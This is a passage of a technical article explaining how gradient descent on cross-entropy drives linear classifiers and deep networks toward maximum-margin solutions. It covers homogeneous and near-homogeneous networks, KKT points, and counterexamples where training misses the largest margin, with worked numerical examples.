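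The shortfall can be much larger with more data. Ji and colleagues prove that for a loss with tail m^(−b), the limiting margin is at least of order N^(−1/(b+1)), and that some datasets attain this bound. For b = 1 and 10,000 examples, the margin can therefore fall short of the maximum by a factor of about 100, up to constants. They also construct losses for which the direction of the weights never converges.

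Convergence to the maximum-margin direction doesn't require an exactly exponential tail. Nacson and colleagues prove it for a wide family of losses that fall faster than any polynomial, assuming that the weights and the gradient each converge in direction. Within that family, exponential tails give the best rate that a fixed step size can achieve, 1/log t. A loss whose slope falls like e^(−m²) gives more weight to the smallest margins, but its gradient vanishes so quickly that the gap can shrink as slowly as 1/√(log t). Tails heavier than exponential don't improve on 1/log t either. This might be one reason to prefer cross-entropy, although Nacson and colleagues say they have no intuitive explanation for why exponential tails are best.

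With hinge loss, the two limits can differ. The solution approaches the maximum-margin separator as weight decay vanishes, but without weight decay, gradient descent generally stops at some other separator, which depends on where it started.

### Large steps

The original theorem requires a step size below 2/(βσ²), where β is the largest curvature of the loss and σ is the largest singular value of the data matrix. For logistic loss summed over the two points in the example, the limit is 2. Practical training often uses step sizes so large that the loss does not fall at every step.

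The small-step condition is unnecessary for logistic loss. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that on linearly separable data, gradient descent with any constant step size eventually reduces the loss at a rate of 1/t and still maximises the margin. With large steps the loss can oscillate at first, as it did in an experiment on classifying 1,000 handwritten 0s and 8s. Bao's early-training theorem does need small steps, and the paper suggests that large ones might speed up the alignment.

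### Data that are not separable

If no linear classifier separates the data, the loss may have a minimum at finite weights, in which case gradient descent converges to it and the margin has no special role. In the earlier four-point example, the logistic loss had its minimum near w = −0.16.

*Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) also covers the cases in between. It shows that any dataset divides uniquely into two parts. An example belongs to the separable part if some weight vector gives it a positive margin without giving any other example a negative one. The weights converge to a finite optimum in the directions spanned by the remaining examples, while in the perpendicular directions they grow like log t along the maximum-margin direction for the separable part.

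Suppose three examples have the input (0, 1), two of them labelled +1 and one labelled −1, and a fourth has the input (1, 3) and the label +1. No classifier can label the first three all correctly. The second weight therefore tends to log 2, the log-odds of two labels against one. The first weight grows without limit, so the direction of w tends to (1, 0). Without the three conflicting examples, the direction would tend to that of (1, 3).

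This problem rarely arises for linear models with many features. If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as examples, then for any set of labels there is a w that reproduces them exactly, so the data are separable.

### The constant term

The theorems above are about classifiers without a constant. When the classifier includes a constant b as an extra weight, gradient descent tends to the solution of

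minimise ‖w‖² + b² subject to a margin of at least 1 on every example

The standard support vector machine, which leaves b² out of the quantity it minimises, puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. Adding b² can move the boundary closer to them.

Nar, Ocal and colleagues built a criticism of cross-entropy on this difference. Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, claim that minimising cross-entropy can leave the boundary extremely close to the training points. Their theorem concerns data that lie in an affine subspace, such as a line or plane that need not pass through the origin. If Δ_1, Δ_2 and so on are the fixed coordinates of the data in the directions perpendicular to the subspace, and B is the value of the constant, the distance from the boundary to the nearest point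 is at most

1/√(1/γ² + B²(Δ_1² + Δ_2² + …))

Here γ is the distance that the support vector machine achieves.

For example, suppose there is one positive example at (4, 1) and one negative example at (2, 1). The support vector machine has w = (1, 0) and b = −3, so its boundary is x_1 = 3, at a distance of 1 from each point. Gradient descent on cross-entropy tends to the direction with w = (1, −1.5) and b = −1.5. Because the second coordinate is 1 for both points, its weight acts as another constant. Splitting the offset of −3 equally between this weight and b adds 2 × 1.5² = 4.5 to the penalised squared length, compared with 9 for using b alone. The boundary is then tilted and only 0.555 away from each point.

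The poor margin comes from the position of the data and the penalty on b, not from the shape of cross-entropy. The distance drops to 0.196 if the points are at (11, 1) and (9, 1), and returns to 1 if they are centred by subtracting their mean.

The margin can improve as the sum of the Δ² terms grows, because B shrinks at the same time. Nar and colleagues suggest that a large sum makes a poor margin more likely, which would follow if B were fixed. In the example, raising the shared coordinate from 1 to 3 brings the distance back up to 0.743, and raising it to 10 brings it to 0.959. When the shared coordinate is large, a small weight on it is enough to replace the constant, so the boundary barely tilts.

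The tilt also doesn't change how new inputs with x_2 = 1 are classified, because the boundary still crosses that line at x_1 = 3, halfway between the classes. The smaller distance matters for changes that move an input off the line, which an adversary might make but ordinary data might never contain.

Nar and colleagues propose training on differences between examples instead. They apply logistic loss to w·(x − x′) for every pair with x from the positive class and x′ from the negative class, then choose b afterwards. The constant cancels in each difference, so the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies without a b² term, and gradient descent tends to the direction of the standard support vector machine. This version still uses logistic loss, which confirms that the loss's shape isn't what makes ordinary training miss the maximum margin.

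To connect the theorem to neural networks, Nar and colleagues treat the outputs of the second-to-last layer as the inputs of a linear classifier. In a four-layer network trained to tell planes from horses in CIFAR-10, those outputs lay in or near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the layer. But a low dimension alone doesn't bring the bound below γ. If the outputs all lie on one line through the origin, as they do in the special case for which Nar and colleagues have a proof, every Δ is zero and the bound equals γ.

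Their network experiment doesn't isolate the cause either, because it changed both the pairing and the shape of the loss. Logistic loss on the differences had failed to give large margins in the input space, so they switched to a squared loss for the network. Training on differences this way made the plane-and-horse network much harder to fool with small changes to the images, and its test accuracy was 94.65%, against 93.65% with cross-entropy. Nar and colleagues say that poor margins aren't peculiar to cross-entropy, and they expect other well-known losses to have the same problem.

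## Margin growth in deep networks

For a linear classifier on separable data, gradient descent on cross-entropy tends to the separator with the largest normalised margin. The proof relies on the scores being linear in the weights, which makes the maximum-margin problem convex. In a deep network, the weights of different layers multiply one another, so the problem is not convex. A weaker result holds for homogeneous networks. Late in training, gradient flow increases a close approximation of the normalised margin, and the parameters tend towards a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem.

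### Which networks are homogeneous

In a homogeneous network of order D, multiplying all the parameters by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^D. A ReLU network with D layers and no biases has this property because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), so each layer contributes one factor of c. Convolutions and max-pooling (taking the largest of a group of values) preserve this property.

Biases usually break homogeneity. If every parameter in a D-layer network is multiplied by c, the contribution of a first-layer bias is multiplied by c^D, like that of the weights, because it passes through all the later layers. The contribution of a last-layer bias is multiplied only by c. Suppose a two-layer network outputs w_2 ReLU(w_1 x + b_1) + b_2, with x and all four parameters equal to 1. The output is 3. Doubling the parameters gives 10, but homogeneity would require 12. Without b_2, the output goes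 from 2 to 8, which is the 2² increase that homogeneity requires.

Skip (or residual) connections add a layer's input to its output. They break homogeneity because the part of the signal that bypasses the layer has one fewer factor of c than the part that passes through it. Activations such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, also break it, because scaling their input doesn't scale their output by a fixed power. An activation that squares its input is smooth and keeps the network homogeneous, but it makes D larger than the number of layers. For example, the two-layer network w_2 (w_1 x)² has D = 3.

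### Lyu and Li's theorem

Lyu and Li make four assumptions.

1. The network is homogeneous. Its output must also obey a version of the chain rule, which ReLU networks do despite the kink at zero.
2. The loss has an exponential tail, as exponential loss, logistic loss and cross-entropy all do.
3. At some time t_0, the total training loss is below a threshold that rules out training errors. The threshold is 1 for exponential loss and log 2 for logistic loss and cross-entropy.
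4. Training follows gradient flow. Gradient descent with small enough steps will also do, but only if the output is twice continuously differentiable in the parameters, which excludes ReLU networks.

The third assumption is stricter than 100% training accuracy, because every example adds to the total loss, even correctly classified ones. In the earlier linear example with 100 copies of one point, the weights (−2, −1) classify everything correctly, yet the total exponential loss is 1.04, just above the threshold. The theorem does not guarantee that training will bring the loss below the threshold.

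For the exponential loss, let S be the total, the sum of e^(−m_i). The smoothed normalised margin is

log(1/S) / ‖θ‖^D

As before, log(1/S) is never above the smallest margin and at most log N below it, so the smoothed version is within log N / ‖θ‖^D of the normalised margin.

Lyu and Li prove that under gradient flow the smoothed margin never decreases after t_0, and that it rises whenever θ changes direction. The loss tends to zero and ‖θ‖ to infinity, so the difference between the smoothed margin and the actual margin tends to zero. They prove the same for gradient descent, using a slightly different approximation of the margin.

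The ordinary normalised margin can still fall for a while. Suppose the linear example has 10,000 copies of the first point instead of 100, and weights of (−4, −2). The total exponential loss is then 0.589, below the threshold. One gradient descent step on this total with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the normalised margin from 0.447 to 0.407, because the copies together outweigh the single point with the smallest margin. The same step raises the smoothed margin from 0.118 to 0.166.

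### Why the smoothed margin never decreases

Under gradient flow, θ moves with velocity −∇S, which is the sum of e^(−m_i) ∇m_i. Lyu and Li split this velocity into a part along θ, of size a, which changes only the length r = ‖θ‖, and a part perpendicular to θ, of size b, which changes only the direction of θ.

1. The loss falls at the rate a² + b². Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to its squared speed, and the two parts of the velocity are perpendicular.

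2. The speed along θ can't be too small. Differentiating m_i(cθ) = c^D m_i(θ) with respect to c, at c = 1, gives Euler's identity, θ·∇m_i = D m_i. The inner product of θ with the velocity is therefore ra = D × the sum of e^(−m_i) m_i. No single e^(−m_i) exceeds S, so every m_i is at least log(1/S), and ra ≥ D S log(1/S). This is positive because S is below 1, so the parameters get longer.

3. The relative growth rate of the smoothed margin is the growth rate of log(1/S) minus D times that of r, or

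(a² + b²) / (S log(1/S)) − Da/r

By step 2, S log(1/S) is at most ra/D. The first term is therefore at least D(a² + b²)/(ra), which equals Da/r + Db²/(ra). The Da/r terms cancel, which leaves

relative growth rate ≥ Db² / (ra) ≥ 0

Growth in length cannot lower the smoothed margin, and any turning raises it.

A two-parameter network that outputs uvx shows the effect. It has one weight per layer, so D = 2. The only training example is x = 1 with the label +1, so the margin is uv and the normalised margin is uv/(u² + v²). With a single example, the smoothed and ordinary margins are equal. Training starts at θ = (u, v) = (2, 0.5), where the velocity is 0.357 along θ and 0.669 perpendicular to it. The formula gives a relative growth rate of 1.22 for the normalised margin at this point.

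| Time t | (u, v) | Exponential loss | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0.5) | 0.368 | 0.235 |
| 17 | (2.69, 1.86) | 0.0067 | 0.468 |
| 1,200 | (3.47, 2.88) | 0.000045 | 0.491 |
| 13 million | (4.69, 4.27) | 0.000000002 | 0.498 |
| Limit | Infinite | 0 | 0.5 |

Gradient flow keeps u² − v² fixed at 3.75, so as both weights grow their ratio tends to 1.

The normalised margin more than doubles in this example, although the network predicts the sign of x throughout. All of the gain comes from balancing the two layers, so a growing normalised margin in a deep network is not, on its own, evidence of a better decision boundary. The alternative definition, which divides the margin by the product of the layers' lengths, gives exactly 1 throughout. Lyu and Li prove that the smoothed form of that version also never decreases. Vardi distinguishes margin maximisation in parameter space,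 which the theorem concerns, from margin maximisation in the space of functions that the network computes.

### Cross-entropy, and the rates of growth

For cross-entropy, let S be the total cross-entropy instead. The smoothed normalised margin becomes

−log(e^S − 1) / ‖θ‖^D

The numerator is the margin at which a single example's logistic loss would equal S. It is zero when S = log 2, which is where the threshold comes from. At low losses it is close to log(1/S). When S = 0.01, for example, the two are 4.600 and 4.605. The proof extends to more than two classes by using each example's soft margin, which is never larger than the gap between the correct class and any other class.

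Lyu and Li also find how fast the loss shrinks and the parameters grow. Up to constant factors,

S ≈ 1 / (t (log t)^(2 − 2/D)) and ‖θ‖ ≈ (log t)^(1/D)

A rough calculation explains the exponents. Once the normalised margin has settled, log(1/S) is proportional to r^D. Each ∇m_i has length of order r^(D−1), so the gradient of the loss has length of order S r^(D−1). The loss falls at a rate equal to the square of this length, which is of order S² r^(2D−2), or S² (log(1/S))^(2 − 2/D) in terms of S alone. Solving the resulting differential equation gives the rate for S, and the rate for r follows from the proportionality between log(1/S) and r^D.

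With D = 1, these rates are 1/t and log t, the same as for a linear classifier. In deeper networks, the parameter norm ‖θ‖ grows more slowly. For ‖θ‖ to double in a three-layer network, log t must grow eightfold, which happens, for instance, when t goes from 1,000 to 10^24. The margins still grow like log t at any depth, because they scale with ‖θ‖^D.

### Where the direction ends up

The maximum-margin problem for a homogeneous network is

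minimise ‖θ‖² subject to m_i(θ) ≥ 1 for every i

With more than two classes, the constraint applies to the gap between the correct class's score and that of every other class. As in the linear case, solving this problem is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin. If the largest normalised margin is γ, the smallest possible ‖θ‖² is γ^(−2/D).

A θ that meets the constraints is a KKT point if there are numbers α_i such that

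θ = the sum over i of α_i ∇m_i(θ), with every α_i ≥ 0, and α_i = 0 whenever m_i(θ) > 1

The linear version had the fixed inputs x_i in place of ∇m_i(θ). For ReLU networks, a generalised gradient replaces ∇m_i at the kinks. In the two-parameter network, the conditions are u = αv, v = αu and uv = 1. Their solutions are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and training from (2, 0.5) tends to the direction of (1, 1).

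Lyu and Li prove that every limit direction of θ(t), rescaled so that its smallest margin is 1, is a KKT point of this problem. A limit direction is one that θ(t)/‖θ(t)‖ comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times.

The smoothed margin never exceeds the largest margin of any θ with length 1, so the growth inequality implies that there are arbitrarily late times at which θ hardly turns relative to the growth of log r. At those times the velocity is almost parallel to θ, which makes θ nearly a positive combination of the gradients ∇m_i, with weights proportional to e^(−m_i). Examples whose margins are well above the smallest have almost no weight. These are the KKT conditions, up to errors that vanish in the limit.

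For smooth networks, Lyu and Li also show that the limit direction, which is a KKT point, exactly solves a linear hard-margin support vector machine whose features are the gradients of the network's output at that direction. But those features depend on where training ended, so another direction could still have a larger margin. A KKT point need not be a local optimum.

The guarantee for finite training times is weak. The theorem may guarantee an error of ε in the first KKT condition only after log ‖θ‖ has grown by an amount of order 1/ε². Ignoring constants, guaranteeing an error of 0.5 could require ‖θ‖ to grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55. In a three-layer network, log t would then have to grow by a factor of about 163,000.

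### Does the direction settle?

Lyu and Li's theorem allows more than one limit direction, so the direction of θ might never converge. In their example of this, the model's output is a smooth, homogeneous function of three parameters, adapted from the Mexican hat function used in optimisation. Gradient flow follows a spiral, and its limit directions form a complete circle.

The growth inequality alone can't exclude this behaviour, because it bounds the sum of the squared turns, not the sum of the turns. For example, turns of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have a finite sum of squares but an infinite sum.

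*Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) proves that the direction does converge if the network's output is "definable". Roughly, this means that the output can be built from finitely many polynomials, exponentials, maxima and similar operations, which rules out endless oscillation. Fully connected, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers qualify, but the Mexican hat example does not. The theorem covers two-class problems trained by gradient flow and assumes the same low starting loss as Lyu and Li's. It puts no other condition on the initial weights and none on the network's width.

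The proof compares how far the direction travels with how much the smoothed margin grows. Let G be the difference between the smoothed margin and its limit. Ji and Telgarsky construct an increasing function Ψ, with Ψ(0) = 0, such that late in training the direction travels no further than a constant times the fall in Ψ(G). Since Ψ(G) starts at a finite value and can't go below zero, the path has finite length and must therefore converge. Existing theorems of this kind excluded either the kinks of ReLU or the exponential in the loss, so Ji and Telgarsky had to rebuild much of the theory.

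The normalised margin of every training example therefore converges, not just the smallest one. The decision boundary also settles, rather than continuing to shift for as long as training runs.

If the gradients of the margins vary smoothly enough, as they do with squared ReLU but not with ReLU, the angle between θ and the direction in which training moves it tends to zero. In the two-parameter network, this angle is 62° at the start and 5° at t = 13 million. For general smooth networks, convergence of the angle to zero is a stronger result than convergence to KKT points, because Lyu and Li's argument shows only that the angle is small at certain times.

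### Vanishing weight decay in networks

Gradient descent and vanishing weight decay lead to the same separator for linear classifiers, but for networks the weight decay theorem has a stronger conclusion than the one for gradient descent. In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) add a penalty λ‖θ‖^r, for any fixed r above zero, to the logistic loss of a homogeneous network that can separate the data. They prove that as λ shrinks to zero, the normalised margin of the global minimiser tends to the largest value any parameters can achieve. The result holds for any depth and width and extends to cross-entropy with more than two classes.

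The reasoning is close to that of Rosset and colleagues for linear models. When λ is small, the penalised loss is roughly

e^(−γ‖θ‖^D) + λ‖θ‖^r

where γ is the normalised margin. As λ falls the minimiser gets longer, and even a small advantage in γ becomes decisive.

In the two-parameter network, for a given product uv, the penalty λ(u² + v²) is smallest when u = v. The minimiser of the penalised logistic loss therefore has exactly the maximum normalised margin, 0.5, for every λ between 0 and 1/4. Without a penalty, gradient flow only approaches this margin as t goes to infinity.

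The theorem is about the global minimiser, but the penalised loss of a network isn't convex, so gradient descent may stop elsewhere. For two-layer networks of infinite width, Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy version of gradient flow gets within ε of the lowest penalised loss in time polynomial in 1/ε and the input dimension. This result doesn't cover finite networks, and it requires a differentiable activation, so it doesn't strictly apply to ReLU. They also show that a nearly optimal solution has a nearly maximal margin, so gradient descent doesn't need to reach the exact minimum.

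### Networks that are nearly homogeneous

Most networks in use have biases, skip connections or both. Ji and Telgarsky trained one such network, a DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 and found that its normalised margins stabilised much as those of a homogeneous network did. They left the explanation as an open problem.

Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) solved the non-homogeneous case for a large class of networks in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*. Earlier extensions, such as one by Kunin and colleagues, covered networks that are homogeneous in separate groups of parameters, where the order may differ between groups. Cai and colleagues point out that this approach leaves out many common activations.

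#### The near-homogeneity condition

For a network whose output f is exactly homogeneous of degree D in its parameters θ, Euler's identity makes θ·∇f − Df equal to zero. Cai and colleagues allow this difference to be nonzero, as long as its size is at most a polynomial in ‖θ‖ of degree D − 1. The output itself can grow like ‖θ‖^D, so the difference becomes small relative to the output as the parameters grow. They also require f and its gradient to grow no faster than they would in a homogeneous network.

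For example, suppose we add a skip connection to the two-parameter network, so that its output is f = (v + wv)x, where v is the first-layer weight and w is the second-layer weight. At x = 1, θ·∇f is v + 2wv and 2f is 2v + 2wv. They differ by v, which is at most ‖θ‖ in absolute value, so the network is near-homogeneous of order 2.

Cai and colleagues prove that combining near-homogeneous layers gives a near-homogeneous network. These layers include linear layers with biases, convolutions, pooling, skip connections, and activations such as GELU, SiLU and softplus. ResNet and DenseNet without batch normalisation are near-homogeneous, with an order equal to their nominal depth, so ResNet-50 has order D = 50.

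#### The stronger separability condition

Scaling up the weights can now turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. In the skip-connection example, take w = −0.5 and v = 2, with x = 1 labelled +1. The output is 2 − 1 = 1, which is correct only because of the skip connection. Tripling both weights gives 6 − 9 = −3, which is wrong.

To exclude such cases, Cai and colleagues subtract an allowance A(‖θ‖), a polynomial of degree at most D − 1 that they derive from the error in Euler's identity. It limits how far the output can be from its leading, exactly homogeneous part. At some point in training, the total exponential loss S must satisfy

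log(1/S) > A(‖θ‖)

For a homogeneous network, A is zero and the condition reduces to S < 1, as before. In the example, A is ‖θ‖. The weights (−0.5, 2) fail because log(1/S) is 1, which is less than ‖θ‖ at 2.06. The weights (1, 1) pass because log(1/S) is 2, which is greater than ‖θ‖ at 1.41.

Some parameters satisfy this condition whenever the leading part of the network can separate the data, because scaling up separating parameters eventually makes log(1/S) larger than A. It is harder to show that training reaches such parameters. Cai and colleagues prove that it does for one small network with skip connections, trained from zero on symmetric, linearly separable data.

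#### The corrected margin

Once the condition holds, gradient flow never decreases the corrected margin

(log(1/S) − A(‖θ‖)) / ‖θ‖^D

The proof follows Lyu and Li's, using the allowance to offset the error in Euler's identity. The loss falls and the norm grows at the same rates as in a homogeneous network. An extension of Ji and Telgarsky's argument shows that the direction of θ converges. If the network is also continuously differentiable and its gradients are close to homogeneous, the limiting direction is a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem for the network's leading part.

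The corrected and ordinary margins end up equal, but they can start far apart. In the skip-connection example, training from (1, 1) raises the corrected margin from 0.293 towards 0.5. The ordinary normalised margin, (v + wv)/‖θ‖², falls from 1 towards 0.5 because the skip connection's contribution shrinks relative to ‖θ‖². When the loss reaches e^(−10), the corrected margin is 0.431 and the ordinary one is 0.694. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the ordinary normalised margin of a residual network rises during training.

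The two margins can also take extremely long to converge in a deep network. Cai and colleagues show that their relative difference is at most of order (log t)^(−1/D). Ignoring constants, this bound for ResNet-18 is 0.86 at t = 10^6 and still 0.74 at t = 10^100.

The leading part also differs from the network in use. In the example, it is wvx, which lacks the skip connection. The leading part of a deep residual network also lacks the skip connections, because only the paths that pass through every layer have all D factors of the parameters. Practical training probably never reaches the point where the other paths are negligible.

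Cai and colleagues extend these results from gradient flow to gradient descent with any fixed step size η, as long as the network is twice differentiable and the loss first falls below a level that shrinks with 1/η. All their theorems are for two classes and exponential loss.

### Stochastic gradients

The theorems so far use the full gradient, but practical training estimates it from small batches. A step on a batch that omits the example with the smallest margin can lower the smoothed margin, so Lyu and Li's argument doesn't directly apply.

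In *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, Schechtman and Schreuder (2025) study SGD with a constant step size on homogeneous networks, with two classes and exponential or logistic loss. Their analysis covers both random batches and the kinks of ReLU. They prove that the normalised margin converges to a positive limit and that the distance from the direction of θ to the set of KKT directions tends to zero. These KKT conditions use the gradients that standard software computes, which can differ from true generalised gradients at a kink.

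SGD normally needs shrinking steps to converge, because random batches keep disturbing the parameters. Here the steps change the direction of θ less and less without any adjustment, because the gradient shrinks as the margins grow, and a step of a given size turns θ through a smaller angle as ‖θ‖ grows. After k steps, the effective step size for the direction is at most of order k^(−c), for some positive c. The random errors then average out, and the direction behaves as if it were climbing the normalised margin by gradient flow.

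Schechtman and Schreuder have to assume that the normalised margin eventually stays above some positive number. Lyu and Li, working with the full gradient, could prove this from the loss being low at a single moment. With random batches, a network that fits the data at one step might in principle stop fitting it later. Schechtman and Schreuder's theorem also doesn't show that the direction converges to a single KKT point.

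### Normalisation layers and attention

Normalisation layers rescale their inputs to a standard size, so doubling the weights just before such a layer doesn't change its output, apart from the effect of small constants that software adds for numerical stability. This behaviour corresponds to order zero, but Cai and colleagues require an order of at least 1.

The definition of near-homogeneity also excludes softmax attention, which transformers use to combine information from different tokens. The softmax sets how much weight each token receives. Scaling up the parameters that feed it concentrates the weight on fewer tokens, but the weights still add up to 1. Variants that replace the softmax with a linear function or a ReLU are near-homogeneous. Cai and colleagues expect that their definition can be generalised to cover normalisation and softmax attention, but leave this for future work.

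*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) analyses other training methods, but again assumes that the network is exactly homogeneous and smooth. None of these theorems covers a standard transformer, which has both softmax attention and normalisation layers.

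## Whether the limit is the largest margin

In a homogeneous network, gradient flow on cross-entropy approaches the direction of a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem. That point always has the largest normalised margin for a linear classifier, but it may not for a network. In some small examples, even a slight change to the final weights would increase the margin. Proofs that the limit is a global optimum exist only for special cases, such as fully connected linear networks and, under some assumptions, infinitely wide two-layer networks.

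### Why a KKT point is enough for linear models

Suppose ŵ satisfies the KKT conditions for a linear classifier, so that ŵ is the sum of α_i x_i, and let w be any other weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The inner product ŵ·w is the sum of α_i (w·x_i), which is at least the sum of the α_i. The squared length of ŵ is the sum of α_i (ŵ·x_i), which equals the sum of the α_i, because α_i is zero whenever ŵ gives x_i a margin above 1. So ŵ·w is at least ‖ŵ‖², which means w can't be shorter than ŵ.

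The argument uses the same vectors x_i to compute the margins of both ŵ and w. In a network, the gradients ∇m_i replace the x_i, and they change with the parameters. A KKT condition at one setting of the parameters therefore gives little information about the margins at a distant one.

The constraints of a network also don't define a convex set. In the two-parameter network with output uvx, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the example at x = 1 a margin of 1, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives it a margin of 0. Both settings are optimal in that network, so a lack of convexity removes the guarantee of optimality but doesn't always lead to a worse solution.

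The difference matters for machine unlearning, which tries to remove an example's influence from a trained model. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) studies a single gradient step that raises the loss on the unwanted example. For a linear predictor, the paper proves that this step gives a model close to the one retrained without that example, because the remaining data have only one maximum-margin separator. For a two-layer network, it proves that the result is close to some approximate KKT point for the remaining data, which may not be the one that retraining would reach.

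### A network that ends at half the largest margin

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give an example with two hidden ReLU neurons and no biases. The output is

v_1 ReLU(w_1·x) + v_2 ReLU(w_2·x)

The inputs are (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1. Suppose the first neuron has a positive output weight v_1 and starts active on both inputs, meaning that w_1·x is positive for each. The second neuron starts inactive on both.

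The second neuron outputs zero on both inputs, so its gradient is zero and its weights never change. Only the first neuron can fit the two inputs. The input with the smaller margin has more influence on the gradient of w_1, so the horizontal part of w_1 never grows, while the vertical part grows without limit. Gradient flow also keeps v_1² − ‖w_1‖² fixed, so v_1 and ‖w_1‖ become nearly equal as they grow.

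After rescaling so that the smallest margin is 1, the limit is w_1 = (0, 2) and v_1 = 2, with the second neuron at zero. This is a KKT point, with α = 2 for both examples. Its squared norm is 8, so its normalised margin is 1/8.

Using one neuron for each input requires a much smaller weight norm. If w_1 = (0.956, 0.239), w_2 = (−0.956, 0.239) and both output weights are 0.985, each neuron is active on only one input and gives it a margin of 1.

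| Solution | Squared norm | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron for both inputs | 8 | 0.125 |
| The same, slightly adjusted | 7.64 | 0.131 |
| One neuron per input | 3.88 | 0.258 |

The last row is the global optimum. A neuron active on both inputs adds v w·(0, 1/2) to the sum of the two outputs, because the horizontal parts of the inputs cancel. That is at most half of |v|‖w‖. A neuron active on one input can add 1.03 times |v|‖w‖, about twice as much. The global optimum also keeps the boundary farther from the inputs. The nearest point where the output falls to zero is 1.03 away from each input, compared with 0.25 for the solution that training finds.

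The middle row shows that the limit isn't even a local optimum. In that row, w_1 changes to (0.05, 1.8), w_2 changes to (−0.447, 0), and v_2 rises from 0 to 0.447. This reduces the norm while keeping both margins at exactly 1. Arbitrarily small changes of the same kind also reduce the norm. The KKT conditions don't detect this improvement because the second neuron's effect on the output is the product of its two layers' weights, and the gradient of that product is zero when both are zero.

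#### How likely such a start is

Vardi and colleagues show that standard random initialisation produces this kind of starting point with positive probability. If the weight vectors point in uniformly random directions, each neuron has a 7.8% chance of being active on both inputs and a 7.8% chance of being active on neither. Either neuron can be the active one, and the active one needs a positive output weight, so the probability of such a start is about 0.6%. Small changes to the inputs don't remove the problem.

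The shortfall grows without limit as the inputs approach opposite directions. With inputs (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), a single neuron needs a squared norm of 200, while two neurons need only about 4. But a neuron is also much less likely to start active on both inputs or on neither, so the probability of the bad start falls to about 1 in 100,000.

Extra neurons also make such starts rare. For the original inputs, the chance that each of ten randomly oriented neurons is active on both inputs or on neither is about one in 100 million. This doesn't prove that a ten-neuron network reaches the global optimum, since other obstacles may remain.

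### Results for different architectures

The table summarises what Vardi and colleagues prove about the limit of gradient flow, assuming the network reaches a low enough training loss. "Can fail" means that for some data and starting weights, the limit is not even a local optimum.

| Network | Linear activations | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two or more layers | Global optimum | Can fail |
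| Two layers, some connections missing | Can fail | Can fail |
| The same, if no hidden neuron's weights are zero in the limit | Global optimum | Can fail |
| The same, if every hidden neuron also has a nonzero input on every example | Global optimum | Local optimum, perhaps not global |
| Two layers, shared weights | Can fail | Can fail |
| Three or more layers, some connections missing | Can fail | Can fail |

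A linear network has no activation function, so its layers multiply together into a single linear predictor. In the fully connected case, the length of that predictor is at most the product of the layers' lengths. The shortest parameter vector that produces a given predictor therefore has layers of equal length, aligned so that the predictor's length equals that product. Ji and Telgarsky had shown that gradient flow aligns the layers and finds the maximum-margin predictor. Vardi and colleagues add that the layers end up equally long, which makes the parameters globally optimal.

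For two-layer ReLU networks, the condition on the neurons' inputs keeps every neuron away from the kink at zero. Small changes to the weights then don't change which examples activate each neuron, and the network behaves like a linear one with a fixed pattern of active neurons. The limit has the largest margin of any nearby solution, but a different pattern might allow a larger one.

Requiring every neuron to have nonzero weights is not enough to guarantee the largest margin. In one example, four neurons each point at one of the inputs (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), all labelled +1. Each neuron is at its kink for two of the other inputs. The squared norm is 8, but turning all four neurons slightly in the same direction makes each one contribute to the output on a neighbouring input, so the same margin can be reached with a smaller norm.

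Convolutional networks share weights between different parts of the input. The last two rows of the table include failures in which every hidden neuron has a nonzero input. A weaker guarantee holds for linear networks of any depth, even those with missing connections or shared weights. In the limit, each layer has the smallest norm possible given the other layers, so any improvement must change at least two layers at once.

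### Parameter space and function space

The maximum-margin problem for a network minimises the size of its parameters, ‖θ‖², but users care about the function that the parameters compute. Among functions that give every training example a margin of at least 1, a global optimum in parameter space computes the one that needs the smallest ‖θ‖². Which function that is depends on the architecture.

A diagonal linear network shows how much the architecture can matter. Each input feature x_i has its own pair of weights, u_i and v_i, and the output is the sum of u_i v_i x_i, so the network is a linear predictor with weights β_i = u_i v_i. For a given β_i, the smallest possible u_i² + v_i² is 2|β_i|. The smallest squared norm of the network's weights that can produce a given predictor is therefore twice the predictor's L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values |β_i|. Minimising the L1 norm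 tends to give predictors that use few features.

Take a single training example at (1, 2), labelled +1. All three predictors in the table give it a margin of 1.

| Predictor β | Euclidean length | L1 norm | Cost in the diagonal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.447 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Gradient descent on an ordinary linear classifier converges to the direction of the first predictor, which has the smallest Euclidean length. The second predictor requires the smallest parameter norm in the diagonal network, and it gives the first feature zero weight. Its boundary is a Euclidean distance of 2 from the example, compared with 2.24 for the first predictor, so the largest margin in parameter space doesn't give the largest distance in input space.

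Training the diagonal network can also lead to the third predictor. Vardi and colleagues start both weights of the first feature at 1 and both weights of the second at 0. The second pair's gradient is then zero, so those weights never change. The network therefore uses only the first feature, and its cost is twice the minimum.

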